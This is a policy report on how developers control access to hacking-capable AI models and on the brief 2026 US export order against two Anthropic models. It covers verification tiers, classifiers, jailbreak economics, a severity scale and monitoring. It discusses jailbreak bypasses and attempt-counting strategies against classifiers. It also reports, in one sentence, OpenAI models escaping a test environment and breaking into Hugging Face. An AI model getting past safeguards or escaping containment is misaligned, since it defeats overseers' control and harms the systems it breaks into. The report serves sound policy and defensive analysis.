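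A separate filter may block a request to a model, or the model's training may make it refuse. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but did not change its training. On the advanced requests described earlier, OpenAI found that Blue raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. So Blue helps with work such as analysing malicious software, but someone who needs a chain of exploits needs access to Red.

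Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and customers who use it through OpenAI's API must connect from an approved IP address.

Anthropic moved to a similar system on October 6, when it announced that Glasswing members would transfer to the highest of three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can join each tier.

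| Developer and tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | code review, malware analysis, incident response | not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | not stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | no default limit |
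| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations | penetration testing, exploit development | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations | testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

An individual applying to Anthropic for access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

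These checks stop people who can't or won't reveal who they are, and they make a banned account hard to replace. A criminal could set up a respectable-looking company, but would have to build its record over many months and risk losing that work in a single ban.

Honest people without the right credentials bear much of the burden. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't apply for Anthropic's upper tiers or OpenAI's Red. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each applicant together with the US government. A security firm also needs separate approval before using the model for clients, which makes it harder for a hospital without its own experts to benefit.

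Identity checks verify the account holder, but somebody else may end up using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse through corporate customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. To make this harder, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic requires regular replacement of access keys. But Anthropic relies on applicants to attest to some of their own security controls, so a careless customer can still be a weak point. Identity checks also can't rule out deliberate misuse by an approved employee.

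### Classifiers that block or reroute requests

The general public gets Fable 5, which has more filters than Mythos 5. Much of the difference between the two comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Axios, Fable 5 sends users who ask about certain high-risk subjects to Claude Opus 4.8. That model is weaker, but it may still answer them.

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to recognise four categories of use. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and exploit development, which professionals routinely do for legitimate reasons. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign use covers secure coding, debugging and fixing known flaws. The classifiers should block the prohibited and high-risk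 categories and let benign requests through.

They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic adds a "safety margin" around the dangerous categories. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for previous models, accepting more mistaken blocks in return for fewer dangerous answers.

Most people who ask about security aren't criminals, so even an accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of those but also blocks 5 per cent of legitimate requests. It would block 99 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of its blocks would be mistaken. Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

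Outside security and biology, stronger safeguards can have very little effect on a model's performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific work. Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, scored 74.6 per cent. Classifiers therefore let the public keep much of the general usefulness that would be lost if the model were withheld completely.

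Anthropic's boundary for finding flaws depends on what other developers have released. Fable 5 should refuse to find flaws that other widely available models can't find, but help find those that many models can. This is sound, because blocking a search that anyone can run elsewhere hurts defenders and barely slows attackers. The rule also means that Anthropic will block less as rivals catch up, even if its own model stays the same.

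### Why developers don't promise to stop every jailbreak

A classifier leaves the dangerous ability in the model and is meant to control when people can use it. It has to infer users' intent from text, even though a maintainer and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Users can also phrase a request in far more ways than a developer can test. Widening the safety margin catches more attacks but blocks more maintainers, and a margin wide enough to guarantee catching every attack would make the model useless for security work. Anthropic therefore aims only to make jailbreaks narrow in what they unlock or hard to find.

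A narrow jailbreak is much less useful to an intruder than a universal one, which works across most harmful requests. Breaking into a company may require finding a flaw, exploiting it, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. A universal jailbreak could cover the whole operation, but one that unlocks only a single step leaves the attacker to do the others without the model's help.

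Skilled people can find a jailbreak quite quickly. Government testers at AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Criminals with similar skills could easily spend that long, though most criminals are not specialists like AISI's testers. The result applies to one model's safeguards at one time, and developers can strengthen safeguards after a jailbreak is reported. But it shows that a safeguard can stop most users and still fail against a small team of experts.

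Developers can make the search harder by using several layers of safeguards and punishing repeated attempts. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In the two stronger models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer until a separate reasoning model has checked it. Suspicious behaviour can also trigger a review of the user's other conversations and a ban.

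Suppose each attempt to get past a classifier has a 1 per cent chance of success. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes an account after five failures, each account has only about a 5 per cent chance of success, and the attacker needs around 20 accounts on average. An attacker can easily get that many if fake accounts are cheap, and the distillers described earlier allegedly used thousands. Classifiers therefore work much better when identity checks make new accounts hard to get.

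### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Jailbreaks differ so much that a government learns very little about the danger from knowing only that one exists. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the severity of the jailbreak behind the June order remained contested. Anthropic responded by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026).

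The scale runs from zero, meaning informational, to four, meaning critical. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

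The total score determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets a zero. According to Riegler and colleagues, the gain is zero when a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert input. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same output today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

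Comparing a jailbroken model with public tools is a sensible way to measure what it adds to an attacker's options. But its score can fall because a rival released a stronger model, even though attackers now have more options. Also, if two public models have equally serious jailbreaks, and each developer counts the other's jailbroken model as a public tool, both could score zero and neither developer would have to fix anything. To avoid this, the rule would have to specify whether a jailbroken commercial model counts as a public tool.

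In late November 2026, Anthropic's published version still described the scale as an early draft. Riegler and colleagues consider it an open question whether the scale will become a shared standard that doesn't depend on one company. Independent assessors would help, since a developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to find an equivalent public tool.

### Monitoring and stored conversations

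A classifier that checks each conversation separately can miss an attack spread over many. One request to examine a file looks ordinary, but similar requests from dozens of related accounts, all about the same hospital's software, may look suspicious. The developer has to keep conversations for a while to connect them, which is why Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers with Fable 5.

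The rule affects organisations that previously had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't store their conversations. Anthropic says the rule changes nothing for consumer plans, where it already stored conversations. Many regulated businesses found retention difficult because they have strict rules about who may see legal documents, financial information or drug-safety reports.

Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems look for serious misuse and warn the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief using the company's credentials. If the company itself is misusing the model, though, the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic presumably relies on choosing customers who are unlikely to do this.

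OpenAI is testing a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI itself would therefore learn about suspicious customers if the signal contains enough information to act on.

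Until Anthropic's new system is ready, eligible members of its verification programme that already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Some customers can therefore use Anthropic's strongest hacking model without the stored records that Anthropic considers necessary to detect sophisticated misuse. These customers are vetted, but the thefts of credentials show why vetting alone isn't enough.

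Monitoring often comes too late to prevent the first attack. By the time a developer notices a pattern, the user may already have a working exploit, and closing the account won't take it back. Closing the account can still stop the next attack, and the account's records may help investigators find the victims.

### What the controls can't reach

All of these controls run on servers that the developer or its business partners operate, so they don't restrict someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The other controls therefore depend on protecting the weights. The precautions described earlier mainly burden the developer's own staff. Selling access to the model makes the weights harder to protect. Glasswing participants could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, which probably meant guarding the weights on several companies' hardware.

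Controls on customer access don't contain a developer's own agents, which can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, The Vanguard USA).

With open-weight models, the developer gives up these controls voluntarily, and users can remove the remaining safeguards cheaply. One developer's controls therefore apply to users of its own model, not to everyone who can obtain a similar capability. Someone Anthropic rejects can download GLM-5.3, and Anthropic cannot stop them. In June, Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quoted Anthropic's warning that other companies might release models like Mythos Preview without safeguards against misuse.

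### The case for keeping them

The controls can still keep the strongest tool away from casual attackers. Open models still seem well behind GPT-6 Astra at carrying out a whole attack. A criminal who can't get past Astra's safeguards therefore has to use a weaker model, find the hardware or a hosting company to run it, and supply more of the skill. Some will manage this, and others will give up or choose easier crimes.

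Hosted models also give their developers records of use, which an open model running on a criminal's own machine doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI can see attempted misuse, close accounts and learn what attackers want. If their safeguards push more attackers towards open models, the companies will see less misuse, but the attackers will also have worse tools.

Access controls also give defenders a head start. Glasswing members had months with Mythos Preview before an open model came close to it, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Giving the model to everyone in April would have helped more defenders, but attackers would have started using it the same day.

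These benefits shrink as other models improve, while the burden on defenders remains. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The researchers have a good case for tasks that open models already do well, and OpenAI could relax Blue's restrictions on those tasks without giving attackers much they don't already have. The argument for strict controls is much stronger where the best closed models are still far ahead, as they seem to be in attacks on well-defended networks.

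## Export control law and the order of June 2026

Under the controls described so far, the developer decides who may use its model. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export control law to make that decision for two of Anthropic's models. Export control law has long covered software and technical data as well as physical goods. It works best when officials can identify what is leaving the country and who is receiving it, and neither is easy to identify when people use a model over the internet.

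### Listed items, private letters and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually starts by listing an item, such as a chip above a certain performance level. An exporter then checks the list entry against the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and applies for a licence if that combination requires one. This process depends on officials being able to describe the item's properties in writing and on the exporter knowing who will receive it.

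No entry on the export control list covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created an entry for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

BIS can also bypass the list by privately informing a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. It normally names a kind of product and a suspect buyer, but the letter to Anthropic named two models and, as buyers, every foreign person.

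The deemed-export rule extends the controls to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals. An employer can follow the rule because it knows whom it has hired and can keep an engineer away from certain files, but the rule is much harder to apply to a website. R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that Anthropic's sign-up process did not ask for nationality, that users can disguise their location, and that an American could forward the model's answers abroad.

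A company subject to a licence requirement can apply for permission, so the requirement is not formally a ban. A chip exporter names a buyer and a quantity in its application. Anthropic would have had to apply on behalf of foreign users it could not identify, for a service that each of them might use hundreds of times a day.

### Querying a model that stays on its server

Suppose someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 to explain an error in a program. The model runs on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. The weights stay there, and only text goes back to Toronto. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that export control rules were built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, and asks whether the export here is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

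Export control law applies most clearly to the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes them as the actual technology, so giving them to a foreign national would be an export in the ordinary sense. But a control on the weights would not affect customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

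Rozenshtein's second possibility is that the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A working exploit might therefore count as controlled technology, while spreadsheet formatting advice would not. This reading would justify blocking certain answers to foreigners, but the order covered all use of both models. The law firm Mayer Brown adds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were needed.

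The order restricted access itself, which is where its legal basis is weakest. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, but a bill that has not been enacted can't settle what existing law means.

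Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* comes to a similar view by examining the word "release". BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees none of the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can use the answers to distil the model, so access amounts to a slow release. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat session a controlled release.

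The analogy is persuasive as law, but it understates the practical threat of distillation. Anthropic says Chinese labs have collected millions of exchanges. Still, a single answer reveals almost nothing about the model, so a rule meant to prevent distillation should restrict bulk collection, and barring a Canadian who asks three questions a day does very little to prevent that.

The article also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exemption for software that is already widely available. This is hard to reconcile with the previous argument, because if giving people access to a model does not release it, selling access to millions of people does not publish it either.

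The legal authorities cited in the letter raise further doubts. The first was a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted by teiss said Commerce had never used it. The second was a regulation on military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking ability of the models gave officials a factual basis for fearing that such users might obtain the models. However, the firm found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

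Rozenshtein considered the authority at least plausible, but he was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later analyses, written with access to its text, are more sceptical. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The government withdrew the order a week later. Commerce could still rely on the same reading of the law in another case.

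### Encryption and intrusion software

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption is dual-use because it protects bank customers and can also hide criminals' messages from the police. Companies could generally export mass-market products only with short, 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a researcher in France broke the weak version's encryption in about eight days. Meanwhile PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991, had spread around the world. Its supporters also printed the source code as a book, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer.

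The government moved most encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. It also lifted most restrictions on publicly available source code. By then foreign firms were selling strong encryption, so the controls were hurting American companies without keeping encryption from anyone determined to have it. Hoefer says the period settled that the government can control intangible code. That slightly overstates the result, because courts had begun to treat source code as protected speech, and the government loosened the rules before the Supreme Court ruled on the question.

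The comparison between encryption software and AI fails in two ways that favour the government. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but building a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Anthropic can also switch off a hosted model within hours, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. Open-weight models are much more like PGP because they also spread as files.

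The other precedent covers hacking tools directly. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added an entry on intrusion software, which gets past a device's protections to extract data or take control. The members were mainly concerned about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The entry covered systems specially designed to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

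When BIS proposed a strict version for the United States in 2015, security researchers objected that it would require licences for ordinary defensive work. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed permission to explain it to that company. BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The United States did not publish its own rule until 2021, and it included a broad exception for defensive exports.

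The phrase "specially designed" worked fairly well for commercial spyware, but it does not describe a general-purpose model whose hacking ability, if Anthropic is right, came from training in coding and reasoning. A rule limited to products made for hacking would miss such a model, while a rule covering any software capable of hacking would include most good programming assistants. The 2015 dispute also resembled the one over Fable 5 because in both cases officials were alarmed by something defenders do every day.

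### Launch, shutdown and return

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licensing system. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Accounts differ on what the government knew before Fable 5's release. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for weeks to look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. A person close to the company, quoted by teiss, said the government had approved the release. TechSpot reports that Anthropic launched the model without briefing the government. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government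 had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. One part of the government may have tested the model while another was still objecting to it, but no public record settles the matter.

Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it in AI. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

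Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Checking who logs in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that businesses had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which might send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without anybody noticing.

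Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15 and negotiated with them for the next two weeks. The first concession came on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more. That makes sense if the government trusted the approved organisations more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

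Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. His letter, as Spencer Fane and DW describe it, relied on three commitments from Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still working with the government to restore access for its other American and foreign partners.

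Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts more ordinary programming work. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is public only in Anthropic's words. If it is accurate, the government's order is harder to justify, because the old safeguards were in place when Commerce issued it.

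### The government's reasons

The government has said little on the record. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI assesses such risks within Commerce, but he gave no findings. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one. For an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say.

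David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave a fuller version. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument for delay doesn't assume that the capability would never spread.

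A claim about the National Security Agency (NSA) would explain the urgency, but no government agency has confirmed it and the details remain classified. According to TechSpot, citing The Economist, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems in an authorised test, "not in weeks, but in hours". TechSpot dates the remark to June 11, the day before the order.

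The claim reached the public third-hand and leaves out important details, such as which version of Mythos the testers used, whether they gave it a starting position inside the network, and what counted as breaking in. Since this was an authorised test, they may have used a version without Fable 5's safeguards. In that case, the result would show how dangerous the underlying model could be, but not whether the public could reach that ability through Fable 5. If the claim is true, though, officials had good reason to be alarmed by a report of even a minor bypass.

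Another possible reason for the order is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer mentions this, but it comes from one report based on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised it. Fear of distillation would at least explain why the order was aimed at foreigners.

Export lawyers can defend the order without any of these claims. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that a quick, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because the government can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. If officials suspend a harmless model, they can restore it in three weeks, but they can't take back an exploit or a set of copied answers. This justifies a short suspension on thin evidence, provided someone then examines the evidence quickly, but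 it justifies a long one only if that examination finds a problem.

### Whether the bypass revealed anything special

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had unlocked nothing unusual. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw. All eight models that Anthropic names produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model among them.

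Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, described only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. The company said then that the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it may not yet have known all the facts. But the omission is a reason to be cautious about claims that nobody else has confirmed, such as that testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and that none found a universal jailbreak.

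Some outsiders supported Anthropic on the central point. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said he had reviewed the research and found some valid results but no unique capability that justified such a reaction. TechSpot also cites experts who told CyberScoop that older Claude models and open Chinese models could do the same things.

These comparisons cover only the answers in Amazon's report. Even if those answers are available elsewhere, the same technique might unlock more dangerous ones. Anthropic says it does not, and that the technique intruded only into the classifiers' "safety margin". That is plausible for a request to find and fix flaws, but outsiders would need the full technique and a set of harder tasks to check the claim.

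Riegler and colleagues object to the order for a different reason. They argue that the finding described a whole system of model, prompt and task, while the government restricted only the model. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the bypass added to what other public models could already do, so one could call the demonstration a weapon and the other a routine repair.

According to Hoefer, the underlying policy choice is whether to restrict a model only when it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or to restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. The first approach avoids pointless controls but requires officials to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act before it is too late to stop the spread, which is why Hoefer thinks critics underrate it.

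The June order fits neither approach well. If officials were looking for added risk, the bypass was poor evidence of it. If hacking ability alone was enough, they should also have restricted GPT-5.5, but Rozenshtein cites reports that they had no plans to control comparable models. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the capability was unique to one developer and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

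The order singled out Anthropic, which also led to suspicions about motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This makes the security concern harder to accept on trust, though it doesn't show that the concern was false. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China but was now denying the models even to close allies.

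More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the practical complaint that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. Many of the people making this argument work for companies that use the models, so they had something to gain, but they are also best placed to judge whether the reported behaviour was ordinary defensive work.

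Justin Sherman criticizes the method rather than the evidence. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) argues that export controls have worked far less well on intangible goods such as software and data than on physical goods. The history of encryption supports him. A customs officer can stop a crate, and a factory has to build each replacement, whereas copying a file takes almost no effort. But a hosted model is different from most intangible goods because the customer never gets a copy. The order stopped almost all use of Fable 5 the same evening, while the encryption controls never came close to stopping the use of PGP. Sherman's argument applies much better to the other ways the ability spreads, such as published weights, stolen files and copied answers.

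### The 18 days as a test

The shutdown looks like a rare test of what happens when a government removes one lab's best models. It removed them but left the closest substitutes available. Anthropic kept selling Opus 4.8, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, which by then had matched Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles though not on building exploits. Users could still download Kimi K2.7. On June 16, four days into the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.6. Someone who wanted the kind of result in Amazon's report had plenty of other sources, so the order caused essentially no delay for that ability.

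None of these models had shown the full ability of Mythos 5, so the order may have achieved more in limiting access to that ability. For 18 days, no attacker, foreign or American, could try to reach it by finding a serious jailbreak in Fable 5. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and it returned with the same underlying model.

The people who certainly lost something were the legitimate users.

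| Who lost access | Model | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| The public, in the United States and abroad | Fable 5 | July 1 |
| US organisations that the government approved | Mythos 5 | from June 26 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | both | Mythos 5 from June 26, Fable 5 after June 30 |
| Other Glasswing partners with Mythos 5, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | still under negotiation on June 30 |
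| AISI, which was testing the models | both | not reported |

AISI's loss of access is particularly awkward because the institute is one of the few independent bodies able to test the model's safeguards, and doubts about those safeguards prompted the order. TechSpot reports that AISI was still evaluating the systems when the order locked it out.

It is much harder to tell whether the shutdown slowed the spread of hacking ability to other developers, mainly because it lasted only 18 days. Suppose, under the constant-rate model described earlier, that an open-weight rival to Mythos 5 would take four months to arrive on average. The chance of its arriving within any given 18 days is then 1 − e^(−18/120), or about 14 per cent. So even if the order had no effect on rivals, there was an 86 per cent chance that none would appear before it ended, compared with 100 per cent if it had stopped them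 all. Seeing no rival in those 18 days is therefore very weak evidence that the order worked.

The dates at least put an upper limit on how long the order could have delayed distillation. A lab collecting Fable 5's answers lost about 19 days of collecting, from the evening of June 12 to July 1. It could have spent those days training on the answers it already had, or switched to Opus 4.8.

There was also no control group. To measure the effect of a restriction on foreigners, one would compare them with people who kept their access. The order as written would have allowed this, since it let Americans keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so everyone lost access at once. Comparing June with May or July doesn't work well either, because new models came out, Anthropic changed its safeguards, and the publicity may have drawn attackers' attention to what such models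 can do.

After the controls were lifted, FBI official Todd Hemmen said the bureau had not yet seen this kind of capability "operationalized at scale", though he expected that it would be, as reported in FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. His remark doesn't show that the restrictions worked or that the danger was exaggerated, because Fable 5 was back on sale by then and attackers may need months to turn a new tool into a working operation.

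Riegler and colleagues say that the episode comes close to a natural experiment about measurement, and it is informative on that subject. The government restricted a model before anyone had agreed on what the bypass added, and restored access after testers had examined the bypass. The episode was too short to serve as an experiment on diffusion, and it lacked the necessary comparison.

The order may have affected other developers' behaviour more than their models' abilities. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. But if the threat of a similar letter made it more willing, an order addressed to one lab had some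 influence on another, at least among companies the US government can reach. The order did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 that August.

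## What a delay is worth to defenders

If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after 143 days, attackers have lost 143 days, but computers are safer only if defenders have used that time. A flaw in a hospital's software in April will still be there in August unless someone has found it, written a fix and installed it on the hospital's machines. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders do this work.

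### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

When Mythos Preview finds a possible flaw in an open-source project, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers, often volunteers, then write a fix, which takes an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. They release the fix in a new version, which everyone who runs the software still has to install.

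Defenders can fix flaws only as fast as the slowest step allows. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a week and reviewers can check 100. A better model that finds 2,000 a week makes the queue grow faster, but maintainers fix no more flaws than before.

Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing, published on May 22, shows where the queue formed. The company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. These are its counts for flaws of high or critical severity:

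| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Anthropic or an outside firm had checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check also confirmed the severity | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because the maintainers asked for them directly. Even so, people had checked little more than a quarter of the model's serious findings. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

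The count of 75 fixes is early. By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and Anthropic was still early in that period. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers released without announcing them.

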